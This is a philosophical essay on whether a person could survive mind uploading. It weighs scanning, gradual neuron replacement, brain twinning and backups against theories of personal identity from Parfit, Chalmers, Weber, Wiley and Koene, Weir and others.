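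Goldwater compares a novel with a painting. A novelist who wants her book to survive can accept the loss of every early copy as long as others remain, but a painter would not accept a perfect reproduction in place of a lost canvas. If people are like novels, a thousand uploads could all be you, and the original body would have no special status, whereas if people are like paintings, every upload is only a reproduction of you. Goldwater does not say which is true, but he thinks that the leading theories of personal identity, including psychological ones, treat people as particular things, like paintings. If he is right, supporters of psychological theories cannot consistently expect to survive as uploads.

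The idea of an abstract person is strange. Parfit thought it inappropriate to love a type as we love a person, and Eric Olson argues that abstract objects can't be people because they don't do anything. Goldwater replies that people do love novels and symphonies, and that authors can revise them. An abstract person might also act through a body, just as someone who believes in an immaterial soul can still say "I run" although only the body runs.

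Goldwater's choice between paintings and novels may leave out a third possibility. A wave in the sea is a particular thing, but it moves through different water and can divide around a rock. A psychological theorist could say that a person is likewise a particular process that can continue in new material. Pessimists can answer that a wave is never halted and stored as a set of instructions, whereas a brain scan might stay on a disk for years. This difference is real, but it concerns the causal link between the original and the upload, and facts about fax machines can't establish whether survival requires a link without such a gap.

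### A scan on Monday

Suppose technicians scan Dave on Monday without harming him and immediately start running a digital copy, DigiDave. The original, BioDave, dies on Friday of an unrelated illness, and DigiDave keeps running. The table is based on the assumptions that DigiDave is conscious and that a scan can pass on a person's psychology in the way each theory requires.

| View | Monday to Friday | After Friday | If the scan had destroyed the brain on Monday |
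|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | BioDave is Dave | Dave is dead | Dave dies on Monday |
| Psychological, with a strict rule against branching | Neither is Dave | Dave has been dead since Monday | DigiDave is Dave |
| Closest continuer, with a final choice on Monday | BioDave is Dave | Dave is dead | DigiDave is Dave |
| Multiple occupancy | Two people, who shared a body before the scan | One is dead and one is alive | There was only ever one person, and he survives |
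| Branching identity | Both were Dave | One branch has ended | Dave continues on one branch |
| Type identity | BioDave is the same token and type, DigiDave only the same type | The token is gone, the type survives | The token is gone, the type survives |
| Persons as abstract objects | Both embody Dave | DigiDave alone embodies Dave | DigiDave alone embodies Dave |

If Dave accepts the closest-continuer theory or the strict rule against branching, he should ask the technicians to destroy his brain during the scan. If it lived until Friday, he would lose decades of life as an upload. That is very hard to believe, which counts heavily against both views. If he accepts a biological view, he can have the harmless scan, but only to leave behind someone who remembers him.

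Dave's choice is harder under multiple occupancy and branching identity. A destructive scan leaves one survivor, while a nondestructive scan leaves two, one of whom will spend the week dying. Cerullo recommends destructive scanning for this reason. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the scan as a split in which Dave survives as both people, perhaps without being identical to either, but Chalmers would still hesitate before a destructive scan. By Thursday, BioDave will have had days of experience that DigiDave does not share. If BioDave asks whether he will live past Friday, a defender of branching identity can tell him only that the man he was on Monday will have a future.

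## Does replacing the brain bit by bit make a difference?

Many people who expect a destructive scan to kill them would let surgeons replace their neurons with artificial ones a few at a time. Part of the attraction is that gradual replacement seems to create no second person, whereas BioDave can meet DigiDave after a harmless scan. The patient can also stay awake. Wiley's *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, published by IEET, describes people who think identity depends on an unbroken stream of neural activity. They say that if the stream stops and later restarts, the result is a new person, even with every memory in place. Scan-and-copy uploading stops the stream, while gradual replacement might not.

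These reasons are weaker than they look. Someone could keep the removed neurons and reassemble the original brain, and Wiley and Koene point to versions of replacement that leave the brain unharmed beside its duplicate. A break in the stream of consciousness can't be fatal in itself either, if patients survive having their brains cooled until electrical activity stops. But those patients wake with the brain they had before. Perhaps people want gradual replacement to preserve the brain itself, as repairs preserve a ship.

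### The operation Moravec imagined

Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) gives a well-known description of the surgery. You lie awake in an operating theatre while a robot surgeon opens your skull and picks out a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. It scans the clump, writes a program that models it, and runs the program on a computer beside you. Fine connections feed the program the same inputs the neurons receive, so you and the surgeon can check that it responds as they do.

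The surgeon then puts tiny relays around the clump and hands you a button. While you hold the button down, the program takes the clump's place. You switch back and forth and should notice no difference. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next. By the end, your skull is empty and your mind runs on the computer, but you have never lost your train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects your old body and installs the computer in a new one. In the *Mind Children* version, which The New York Review of Books quotes, the abandoned body goes into spasms.

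A human brain contains about 860 million clumps of that size, so a surgeon who replaced one every second would need about 27 years. The button is also a weak safeguard because, like Schneider's chip test, it could reveal a faulty program but not fading experience or a new person who had your memories.

Moravec does not think the slow method is necessary, and he offers a single scan for "the squeamish." He believes that a person is a pattern and a process, whatever matter carries it, and that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original. Anyone who would accept his surgery but refuse his scan needs a different theory, one in which the patient survives gradual replacement but not copying.

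### One hundred months

Chalmers turns gradual replacement into an argument for survival. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works in exactly the same way. They replace another 1 per cent the next month, and after 100 months no neurons remain. Chalmers assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout, as his argument about fading experience is meant to show. He then reasons as follows:

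1. In each month, the person at the end is the person who was there at the start.
2. If that is true of all 100 months, the person at the end of the last month is Dave.
3. Therefore, the person with the silicon brain is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity. To reject the first, you have to say that Dave died in some month, even though the surgeons replaced only 1 per cent of his brain that month. Chalmers would then divide that month's work into smaller steps, down to a single neuron. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of a brain cell might do the same without anyone noticing.

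Arguments of this form are called sorites arguments, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating that reasoning often enough leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The argument about Dave could be flawed in a similar way. In the middle months, there may be no fact about whether he still exists. Or survival may come in degrees, so that Dave survives to a large degree as next month's patient and to a smaller degree as later ones. He would then die slowly over eight years, and nobody could name the month of his death.

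Chalmers sees no good reason to believe that Dave is slowly dying rather than surviving. Our brains also replace their matter over the years, and he asks why the surgery should gradually kill Dave if that process doesn't kill us. He concludes that, insofar as we ordinarily survive for many years, we could survive gradual uploading too.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that replacing parts is harmful in itself, but it does not address the change of material. A living brain takes in molecules and builds them into living cells, whereas Dave's surgeons put in chips that are not alive. Someone who thinks that you are a living brain can therefore say that Dave dies gradually as the living part shrinks, and that this does not happen to the rest of us.

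People who think they are the whole organism have less reason to worry about the surgery. The philosopher Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that the standard biological view does not treat the brain as essential to an organism's survival. Dave might live on with an artificial brain, much as a heart patient lives on with an artificial heart. On this view, the fatal step in Moravec's operation is the last one, when the surgeon disconnects the body.

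Chalmers thinks the best case for survival is one in which Dave stays awake during the surgery. If replacing a few neurons at a time never interrupts his consciousness, it continues through the whole operation as a single stream, and Chalmers argues that this is enough for the original person to survive. Wiley and Koene reply that the idea of such a stream may simply be mistaken. Even if it isn't, the argument shows at most that an unbroken stream is enough for survival, not that survival requires one.

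### Speeding up the surgery

If Dave can survive 100 months of surgery, it is hard to see why he could not survive the same surgery in a few hours. The surgeons would replace the same neurons, one at a time, with the same chips. Chalmers then imagines the surgery taking minutes, and then seconds. The limit is instant destructive uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once. If there is no difference in principle between a few seconds and an instant, Dave survives that too. Someone who chose gradual replacement as a safe alternative to destructive uploading has then accepted something very close to it.

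Chalmers is not certain that the last step is sound. At high speeds the surgeons would replace large pieces of the brain from one moment to the next, and the case for continuous consciousness would be weaker. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate brains, part neuron and part silicon, play a vital role in preserving Dave's identity, and that an instant replacement skips them.

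The ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus lends some support to this reply. A crew replaces a ship's planks one by one until none of the original timber is left. It is natural to call this the same ship, and Chalmers thinks that remains plausible even if the work takes only days or minutes. A duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. But he hesitates to apply this to people. Whether Dave is alive seems to be a deeper question than whether the ship is the same, which may depend partly on how we use words.

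### Is there a safe speed?

Wiley and Koene argue that a person survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading, or neither. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that technicians use the scan to build a physical brain from artificial neurons, atom for atom identical to the one gradual replacement would have produced. They then link the two methods through instant replacement, in which billions of artificial neurons settle beside the biological ones, learn to imitate them, and all take over at once when a master switch is flipped.

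The obvious difference between instant replacement and this kind of scan-and-copy uploading is where the new brain ends up. An artificial neuron might sit 10 to 100 micrometres from the neuron it replaces, while a copied brain could be across the room or light-years away. If distance mattered, there would be either a sharp limit beyond which you died, or a range over which you partly survived and a new person partly came into existence. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd. They add that the tiny shifts in a replacement, summed over billions of neurons, come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. This sum proves little, since if a thousand people each take a one-metre step, nobody has travelled a kilometre. But few people would say that distance alone could kill you, so the new brain's location probably doesn't matter.

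They make the same argument about speed. Surgeons would need about 1,000 days to replace 86 billion neurons at 1,000 a second, 100 days at 10,000 a second, and one day at a million a second. Even Dave's 100 months would require about 330 neurons a second, day and night. If speed mattered, a tiny increase at some point would turn a life-saving operation into a fatal one, even though patients on either side of that point would wake with physically identical brains. The alternative is again a blend of two people, which Wiley and Koene rule out in their article for IEET because they take survival to be all or nothing.

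They also suspect that our sense of what is safe depends on our size. We trust movements too small to see and worry about those we can see, but much smaller or larger aliens might set the limit at a different size.

Wiley and Koene deny that they are exploiting a sorites puzzle. In that puzzle, everyone agrees that a mound of sand is a heap and a single grain isn't, and the only question is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends of the scale differ at all. Wiley and Koene prefer the simpler theory that the ends don't differ until someone gives a reason to think they do. They recommend optimism about both methods, but a pessimist could use the same reasoning to reject both.

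It is fair to ask anyone who treats the methods differently to name a relevant difference besides speed. But the identical results prove less than Wiley and Koene suppose. A forged banknote could match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery because of where it came from. Weber similarly objects that survival depends on causes as well as on what the later person is like.

### Trees, cars and immanent causation

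Weber defends what he calls selective optimism, the view that we can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy uploading. He starts with ordinary objects. A tree that sheds its leaves and grows new ones is still the same tree, but it would be a different tree if all its cells were replaced in an instant. Your car is still the same car after a garage replaces a worn part, but not if the mechanics replace every part overnight. Philosophers also assume that the crew of the ship of Theseus replaces its parts gradually. If the speed of replacement never mattered, we would be wrong about all these cases.

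Wiley and Koene could answer that we *are* wrong about them, so Weber also explains why speed should matter. He thinks speed is only a sign of something deeper, immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state brings about its own later state. For example, a ball is red and round today because it was red and round yesterday. In ordinary, or transeunt, causation, one thing affects another, as when a hammer dents a car door.

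Weber holds that a material object persists only if enough immanent causation links its earlier and later states. He imagines a statue by Michelangelo that has crumbled over the centuries. Even if we gathered all the original matter and arranged it exactly as before, we would have made a replica, because the statue's earlier state would not have produced the later one in the right way. This rule may be too strict for some objects. If you take a bicycle apart, post the pieces and reassemble them, you seem to have the same bicycle. But you have kept the bicycle's parts, and destructive uploading doesn't keep the brain's.

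Weber measures immanent causation during a replacement by the share of old parts among those producing the object's next state. A new part counts as old once it is incorporated into the whole. Each step must therefore be small, so that plenty of old parts remain to absorb the new ones, and the surgeons must work slowly enough for one batch to be absorbed before too many others arrive.

He illustrates this with an object with 100 equal parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment and 97 are old, so the level of immanent causation is 97 per cent. At five parts per unit it falls to 85 per cent, and at ten to 70 per cent. Replacing all the parts at once reduces it to zero.

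The same arithmetic gives a general rule. The whole replacement takes time *T*, and each new part takes time *k* to become an old one. Once the replacement is well under way, the level is 1 − *k*/*T*, which is zero if *k* equals *T*. The table applies this rule to a brain.

| Time taken to replace the brain | If a chip becomes an old part in 1 second | In 1 day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 97% |
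| 100 days | Almost 100% | 99% | 70% |
| 1 day | Almost 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 minute | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| All at once | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The safe speed therefore depends almost entirely on how long a chip takes to become part of the brain. Weber says that chips become old parts as they start to play an active role in the brain, but he doesn't say how long that takes. A chip would start sending signals to its neighbours within a fraction of a second. If that is enough, Dave could survive having his whole brain replaced in a minute, though most people wouldn't call that gradual. If a chip must first spend weeks taking part in learning and memory, even a 100-day operation might be risky.

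### From the brain to the person

According to Weber, gradual replacement involves one piece of mental hardware, which slowly changes from an organic brain into a silicon one. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy uploading involve two, because one brain is destroyed and another takes over its work.

This matters only if your survival depends on your hardware, and psychological theorists disagree about that. On the narrow view, your later mental states must depend on your earlier ones through a brain that continues to exist. On the wide view, any causal link is enough, including a scan. Weber thinks the narrow view has the best claim to be called standard. Someone who holds the wide view can agree with everything he says about trees and cars and still expect to survive a scan, so his argument won't change their mind. But it does show that people who, like Weber, would choose replacement and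 refuse a scan need not be confused.

Weber's argument is stronger against scanning than in favour of replacement. He calls continuity of mental hardware "the necessary condition" for survival, but meeting a necessary condition doesn't guarantee survival. His examples also exchange like for like, leaf for leaf and car part for car part. If a gardener gradually replaced a tree's cells with plastic devices that did the same jobs, the level of immanent causation could be very high throughout, but many people would say that the tree had slowly died and a machine had taken its place. Weber treats the question of whether the silicon object is still a "brain" as merely verbal, but for someone who thinks that they are a living brain, it determines whether they still exist.

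If survival requires continuous hardware, copying an upload to a new computer is as dangerous as scanning a brain, so anyone who hopes to travel or live for centuries as an upload has a problem. Moravec imagines minds moving between computers at will, or running on a machine that shuffles them among processors from moment to moment. A person who survived years of surgery to replace their brain gradually could still die in a routine computer upgrade, unless technicians replaced the computer's parts gradually too.

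### Can a difference of degree be a matter of life and death?

Immanent causation comes in degrees, so Weber faces the choice that Wiley and Koene present. If Dave survives at 97 per cent and dies at zero, either survival fails at an exact point or there is a range of cases in between. Weber accepts this but replies that the same is true of trees and cars, so it is no special objection to his view of people. An exact point might exist even if we cannot discover it, but Weber finds a vague threshold more plausible. Above it survival is complete, so a patient at 97 per cent is fully alive rather than 3 per cent dead, and below it there are borderline cases.

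We can accept that there may be no fact about whether a repaired car is the same car, but few people can think this way about themselves. Weber suggests this is because we imagine our own future from the inside. We can imagine waking up, but we can't imagine having a borderline case of an experience. This may explain why partial survival seems impossible, but it doesn't show that partial survival is impossible.

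A difference of degree can settle whether someone survives. A brain can recover from a very short time without oxygen but not from a very long one, even though no doctor could name the exact second at which recovery becomes impossible. Lack of oxygen, however, leaves damage that doctors can find. In Wiley and Koene's examples, patients wake from fast and slow operations with the same brains, memories and plans. If the fast operation killed people, neither the patients who woke from it nor their doctors could detect anything missing. That makes it harder to believe that a faster operation could be as bad for the patient as death normally is.

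### The case against both methods

Some philosophers accept that instant and gradual uploading are equivalent, and doubt that you would survive either. Wiley and Koene quote a passage from Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, that treats a person as a thing with properties. That thing would have to move instantly from the brain to the computer, without passing through the places in between. Schneider and Corabi call this kind of motion "oddly discontinuous" and see considerable reason to doubt that anyone would survive an instant destructive upload. They are also pessimistic about gradual destructive uploading, because they think it raises exactly the same problems.

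Moravec's operation shows how that could be so. Each time the surgeon replaces a clump, the clump's function stops in the skull and starts in the computer, and nothing travels between them. Doing this 860 million times splits one large jump into many small ones, but each replacement still involves a jump. Wiley and Koene also notice that each neuron's function jumps, but they conclude that the jumps are harmless because, in their view, a mind has no location and so never has to travel.

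A selective optimist can avoid the problem without going that far. If the chips stay inside the skull, the person does not have to move, because a single object stays in place while its parts change. Moravec's case is harder because his computer stands beside the patient. Even so, the patient might spread into the computer and then withdraw from the brain without a sudden jump, as a company can move offices one department at a time. This reply works only if one person can be partly in a brain and partly in a machine. If it works, gradual replacement has an advantage over instant uploading that Schneider and Corabi deny.

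### Joining half a brain to a machine

In *continuity in uploading*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong imagines a mind that expands from the brain into silicon and uses both until the brain dies. The writer is sceptical of destructive uploading but would probably still count the silicon part as "me" and see the loss of the brain as minor brain damage. However, the writer can't say how short the overlap could be before the process became copying followed by death.

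*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes a procedure with this kind of overlap, proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. It builds on the epilepsy operation in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. The operation may split a patient's consciousness, but it can leave their memory and personality unchanged. Watanabe would insert electrodes into the cut and connect each living hemisphere to an artificial one. If the corpus callosum normally unites the consciousness of two hemispheres, an artificial connection might do the same. Surgeons could later join the two artificial hemispheres, and the patient's mind might continue there after the body died.

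In 1986, Moravec similarly imagined connecting the cut ends of the corpus callosum to an external computer. The computer would pass messages between the hemispheres, learn to think as they did, and gradually take over as the brain aged.

Watanabe's method might let consciousness continue without interruption, and surgeons would not have to replace billions of neurons individually. But the artificial hemispheres start out empty. Sharing experiences through a connection to the brain wouldn't automatically give them decades of memories, so they would have to acquire those before the brain died.

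The procedure also brings back the problem of copies. The Oxford Uehiro Centre article describes C, a patient with an untreatable illness. Cutting the corpus callosum divides his mind in two. Connecting an artificial hemisphere to each living one gives two minds, each half living and half artificial. After surgeons join the artificial hemispheres to each other, the author counts three minds: one in each living hemisphere and one in the artificial pair. They can't all be identical to C, since one could die while the others lived.

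Unbroken consciousness therefore doesn't guarantee a single survivor. Immanent causation doesn't seem to pick one out either, because the artificial hemispheres would already have worked as parts of C's brain before the separation. C could avoid having rivals if his living hemispheres died while still connected to the artificial ones, but then his survival might depend on whether they died before or after the separation.

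The author compares the procedure to the formation of identical twins. About 1 in 200 early embryos split in two within the first couple of days. The twins are not numerically identical to each other or, the author says, to the embryo they came from. On whether that embryo survives, the author answers, "Maybe. Yes, and also no", and thinks the same may be true of C if he is a mind. If he is a human organism, he dies of his illness.

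That answer is easier to accept for the embryo than for C, because an embryo at that stage has no mind and expects nothing, whereas C is dying and wants to know what will happen to him. The author suggests that C should ask instead whether what matters to him would continue. It might, even if none of the later minds was C.

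## Could a copy give you what matters even if it is not you?

Most people take a special interest in their own future and assume this makes sense only because they will be the person living it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* entry gives as the natural starting point. If this assumption is right, an upload that is not you can do no more for your survival than a healthy stranger could. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejects it and argues that you could cease to exist and still have nearly everything you wanted from survival.

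### Dividing a person in two

Parfit's main argument concerns an imaginary operation. Suppose you are one of three identical triplets. An accident has ruined your body and your siblings' brains, but your brain and their bodies are healthy. The argument goes as follows:

1. If surgeons moved your whole brain into a sibling's body, you would survive. You would have received a new body, much as other patients receive a new heart.
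2. People have survived strokes and injuries that left them with one working hemisphere. You would therefore also survive if surgeons moved one hemisphere and destroyed the other.
3. Now suppose surgeons move both hemispheres, one into each sibling's body. Two people wake up, each with your character and apparent memories of your life.
4. Your relation to each of them is the same as your relation to the sole survivor would have been. Nothing is missing, so the double transplant cannot be as bad as death.
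5. But you are not identical to either of them.
6. Therefore identity is not what matters in survival.

You can't be both people, and neither has a better claim to be you. The same is true of two uploads made from one scan. It is hard to accept that the two people are a single person with two bodies, because they might live on opposite sides of the world, meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other, and that single person would then be playing against himself.

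Parfit's argument depends mostly on the claim that the operation isn't as bad as death. He asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares someone who dreads division to someone who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and thinks it would kill him. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side. Division could be somewhat worse than ordinary survival, because both people would want to write the same book and would love the same partner. It could also be better for someone who had always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher.

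No surgeon can perform this operation, and Parfit admits that it will probably never be possible to divide the lower brain without damaging it. He considers this a merely technical obstacle, because he uses the case only to find out what we care about.

### Relation R and its causes

Parfit calls what does matter relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit counts connectedness as strong if the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that nearly every actual person has.

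He sums up how this relates to identity in a formula:

PI = R + U

PI is personal identity, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between you and only one later person. Division removes U and leaves R. Parfit argues that U can make only a small difference to the value of R, because a second survivor in another room does not change your relation to the first. Nearly all the value of being identical to a future person must then come from R.

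Whether you could have relation R to an upload depends on which causes count. On the narrow psychological view, only the normal cause counts, and that requires enough of your brain to continue to exist, so a scan-and-copy upload doesn't qualify however accurate it is. If any reliable cause counts, an upload from a well-tested scanner qualifies. If any cause counts, an upload from an untested scanner that happened to get everything right also qualifies, which could matter to the first people who try uploading.

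Parfit thinks psychological continuity preserves what matters, whatever causes it. He imagines artificial eyes that give blind people the same visual experiences as natural eyes by sending signals along the optic nerve. Someone might refuse to call this seeing, but it would be just as good. Similarly, if an unreliable treatment happens to cure you, you are as healthy as if a reliable one had.

These comparisons are persuasive only if a brain is valuable for what it does, as an eye is. Parfit argues that it is. Nobody minds receiving a transplanted organ that works as well as the old one, and he thinks the only good reason to treat the brain differently is that it carries relation R. In that case, anything else that carried R would do instead. He thinks it is reasonable to have a mild preference for keeping your original brain, like preferring your own wedding ring to an exact duplicate. A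 pessimist can answer that your brain matters to you because you are your brain. Thomas Nagel gave a version of this view, and Parfit admits that his reply to Nagel may fail.

### From brain halves to uploads

Chalmers draws on Parfit when he recommends that optimists treat a harmless scan as fission. An optimist who follows Parfit can agree with the pessimist that DigiDave is not Dave, but deny that this is bad for Dave.

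However, the transplant argument doesn't fully support this reply. Each of your siblings' bodies receives half of your living brain, so relation R has its normal cause. After a harmless scan, BioDave has all of Dave's brain and DigiDave has none of it. You could accept the whole argument about the triplets, including its conclusion that identity is not what matters, and still think that enough of your living brain must survive. An optimist therefore also needs Parfit's separate claim that any cause of relation R will do, which depends on the example of artificial eyes and the comparison with other organs.

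Parfit also says a later person's body should be similar enough to yours to allow full psychological connectedness. An upload without a convincing body might lose some of what he thinks matters, even if it emulated your brain perfectly.

If BioDave is dying a few days after the scan, Parfit thinks DigiDave's survival should give BioDave almost everything that matters. In support, Parfit describes sleeping pills he used to take, which let him stay awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half of that hour. Anything he decided in that half hour would be lost unless he wrote it down, and he once found a letter under his razor that he could not remember writing. During that time he was in a position like BioDave's, because the man who woke up would continue from an earlier point in the evening, yet falling asleep was not like dying.

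The comparison leaves out that the man who found the letter had the same brain as the man who wrote it, which many people will think is a crucial difference. Parfit concedes that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He also limits it to short overlaps between the original and the copy. If the copy had lived its own life for forty years, he thinks its survival would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

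Chalmers raises a practical worry about the fission reply. If Dave survives as both people, and survival is what matters, DigiDave may have as good a claim as BioDave to Dave's house and friends. But the relation that gives Dave reason to care about someone need not also determine who owns his house. A court could divide the property, or leave it all with BioDave, without deciding what matters in survival.

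### Johnston's defence of ordinary self-concern

The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks Parfit draws too general a conclusion from a strange case, as Weir (2024) describes in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. Johnston holds that identity is what matters in ordinary life. He accepts that if you were about to divide, it would be reasonable to extend your self-concern to the two people who woke up, even though neither would be you. But he doesn't think this exception shows that identity never matters.

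Ernest Sosa defends the value of identity with an analogy. Someone who loves cubes, but has never cared about six-sided or square-faced things, learns that a cube just is a solid with six square faces. She should keep loving cubes and start valuing solids with six square faces. Likewise, if identity turns out to be psychological continuity without branching, we should value that. Unlike Johnston, Sosa applies this even to division, so he has to say that one upload could give you what you want but two could not, which Parfit finds absurd.

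Weir answers with his own analogy. If you treasured an amethyst because you believed it prevented drunkenness, it would be reasonable to value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. He thinks it is likewise reasonable to value identity less after learning that it is only continuity, since we valued it as something deeper.

Which analogy fits depends on why we care about surviving. The owner of the amethyst has a specific reason for valuing it, and that reason is false. Most people want to be alive next year without having any theory of what that involves, and Johnston denies that their concern ever depended on believing in a soul or a further fact. Guillot and O'Brien defend self-concern more directly in *Self Matters*, arguing that grasping that an event involves *me* is itself a reason to care about it. If so, Weir has not shown that a reductive theory should make anyone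 value survival less. But neither reply establishes whether the upload's experiences will involve the patient.

Weir also objects that people interested in uploading have to consider the bizarre cases that Johnston sets aside. This is a good reason not to rely on Johnston's rule about ordinary life when deciding whether to upload, but it doesn't settle how far exceptions to the rule should go. Someone might reasonably extend their self-concern to a person with half of their living brain but not to a computer with none of it.

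### Caring about someone who is not you

Animalists, who hold that each of us is a whole human organism, can reject Parfit's argument at the start, because on their view you stay behind when your brain is transplanted. Yet it seems that you should care about what happens to the person who wakes up with your memories. Some animalists agree, including Eric Olson, who has argued that our practical concern for a future person need not follow numerical identity. An animalist who accepts this reaches Parfit's conclusion without any case of division. Permanent vegetative states also give that conclusion some support, since the organism survives but has little to look forward to or dread.

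An animalist could therefore think they would not survive uploading and still want to be uploaded. They would have to decide whether their concern for the person with their brain extends to a person with only a record of it, because animalism doesn't settle that.

### Will I feel it or not?

Suppose the technicians warn you that your upload will wake in severe pain. It seems to matter a great deal whether you or somebody else will feel that pain, and a third possibility is hard to imagine. Relation R comes in degrees, so it seems to be the wrong sort of thing to settle which of the two it will be.

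Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, agrees that personal identity isn't what matters, since he can imagine having had a different body, character and life. He cares instead about his "minimal self", the first-person point of view that makes an experience his. His objection is that his stream of consciousness may or may not continue after the upload, and nobody has a theory that predicts which.

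Gäb says he knows that his minimal self lasts from one day to the next because his experiences go on seeming like his own. But an upload would have the same evidence on its first morning, since its experiences would seem like its own and it would remember yesterday's as its own too. Either this evidence should be good enough for the upload as well, or Gäb doesn't know that he survived the night.

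Division also poses a problem for the idea that "Will I feel that pain?" must have a yes-or-no answer. If both recipients will wake in pain, you can't expect to feel the two pains together, because nobody will feel both. The two halves are equal, so nothing about them could make one pain yours and the other somebody else's. Parfit thinks only something like a soul could do that, and he finds no evidence of one.

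Still, Parfit doesn't claim that the worry goes away. He expects that he would be afraid to press the teletransporter's button, much as he is afraid when he looks down through a window at the top of a skyscraper, even though he knows he is safe. He also allows that only a further fact might justify anticipating pain. In that case, people who reject the further fact should perhaps stop anticipating even the pain of tomorrow's visit to the dentist. An upload might then give you everything ordinary survival does, but neither would give you what you thought ordinary survival was.

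### The dilemma for transhumanism

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Weir argues that their usual case for uploading depends on two incompatible views of identity. They say we should want to upload because we would escape death and enjoy a far better life. This appeals to a deep concern for one's own future, which Weir, following Parfit, thinks makes sense only if identity is a further fact. But they also say we can survive uploading because a person is a psychological pattern that a computer could continue. This is a reductive view of identity, and Parfit argues that on such a view identity is not what matters.

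Transhumanists who keep the reductive view have to explain why anyone should care so much about continuing to exist, and they have to stop calling death a great tragedy. Parfit redescribed his death as the fact that no later experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and found that this made it seem less bad.

Those who adopt the further-fact view can go on dreading death, but they cannot tell whether uploading would prevent it. Weir doubts that Chalmers's gradual replacement helps. He could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced with Lego, but he would not infer that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's chips do the neurons' work, but Weir points out that this helps only if doing the same work preserves identity, which is what Chalmers is trying to prove. A superintelligent machine could not find the answer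 either, because the further fact doesn't follow from anything it could measure. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 47 per cent of those who held a further-fact view called teletransportation death and 33 per cent called it survival.

Weir is right that much transhumanist writing appeals to a kind of self-interest that its theory of identity may not support. He cites Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which a blissful being writes to the reader as "Your Possible Future Self". But the dilemma gives no reason to prefer an ordinary life to uploading. If there is no further fact, ordinary survival lacks it too. Parfit says that ordinary survival is then "about as bad as" being destroyed and having a replica. On a reductive view that allows any cause, a patient who lacks the usual reason to upload also lacks the usual reason to take heart medicine.

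Weir also needs a stronger claim than Parfit was willing to make in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit considers an Extreme Claim, that without a further fact we have no reason for special concern about our own futures, and a Moderate Claim, that relation R gives us such a reason. He thinks both are defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. A transhumanist who accepts the Moderate Claim can hold that uploading is possible and worth wanting for the same reason. Weir says Parfit's arguments appear "fatal" to transhumanism as most people understand it, but that is true only if the Moderate Claim is false or justifies only very weak concern.

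This does not answer a more limited objection from Weir. If psychological links are what matter, people who want to keep what matters should avoid changes that break those links. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about yourself in forty years than about yourself tomorrow, because fewer direct links will remain. An upload that made itself vastly more intelligent might lose as many links in a year as a person would in forty. On this view, the better the transhumanist future is supposed to be and the longer it lasts, the less reason you have to think of it as yours.

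### A reason that does not depend on surviving

If the Extreme Claim is true, or if R must have its normal cause, self-interest gives you no reason to leave an upload behind, but you might still have other reasons. Parfit says that even someone who believed in a further fact, and knew that neither person produced by his division would be him, should want at least one of them to live, because that person could finish his book and be with the woman he loved.

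Weir doubts that reasons of this sort would move many people. He finds the thought of leaving behind digital replicas of himself unsettling, and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. But someone might want an upload for the sake of other people. A dying mother could want her young daughter to grow up with someone who remembers the girl's birth and loves her. This reason doesn't depend on the mother surviving, or on any theory of identity.

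It does depend on the daughter. Weir points out that we want our friends and relatives themselves to be happy, not just people with their characteristics. The daughter may feel the same about her mother and see the upload as a stranger with her mother's memories. If the upload isn't conscious, it wouldn't love her, though it could still finish a book.

Wanting an upload for what it can do also risks treating it as a tool. Parfit notes that an egoist who cared about his successor only in this way would have no reason to mind the successor's pain, as long as the book got written. A conscious upload would have interests of its own and might abandon the book. Anyone who made one for a project or a family would owe it something, as parents owe something to a child they had partly to please the grandparents.

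These reasons are also narrower than the hope of living forever. They don't justify destroying a healthy brain, because a healthy person can finish the book and raise the child without an upload. They last only as long as the projects and the people do. The dying mother has a reason to want an upload that could bring up her daughter, but not to want it to run for thousands of years after her daughter dies.

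## Do backups, extra copies or reconstructions keep a person alive?

Suppose technicians scan Ruth's brain in January without harming her, and store the scan as a file without running it. In June she makes peace with her brother after years of silence. In December she dies in an accident, and the technicians run the file. The upload wakes up believing it is January and her brother still isn't speaking to her.

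An optimist can say that Ruth has lost eleven months of one life. The loss is real, but people survive a similar loss when a head injury wipes out their memory of a year. A pessimist will say that Ruth is dead, just as she would have been without a backup, and that a new person has woken up who wrongly believes she is Ruth.

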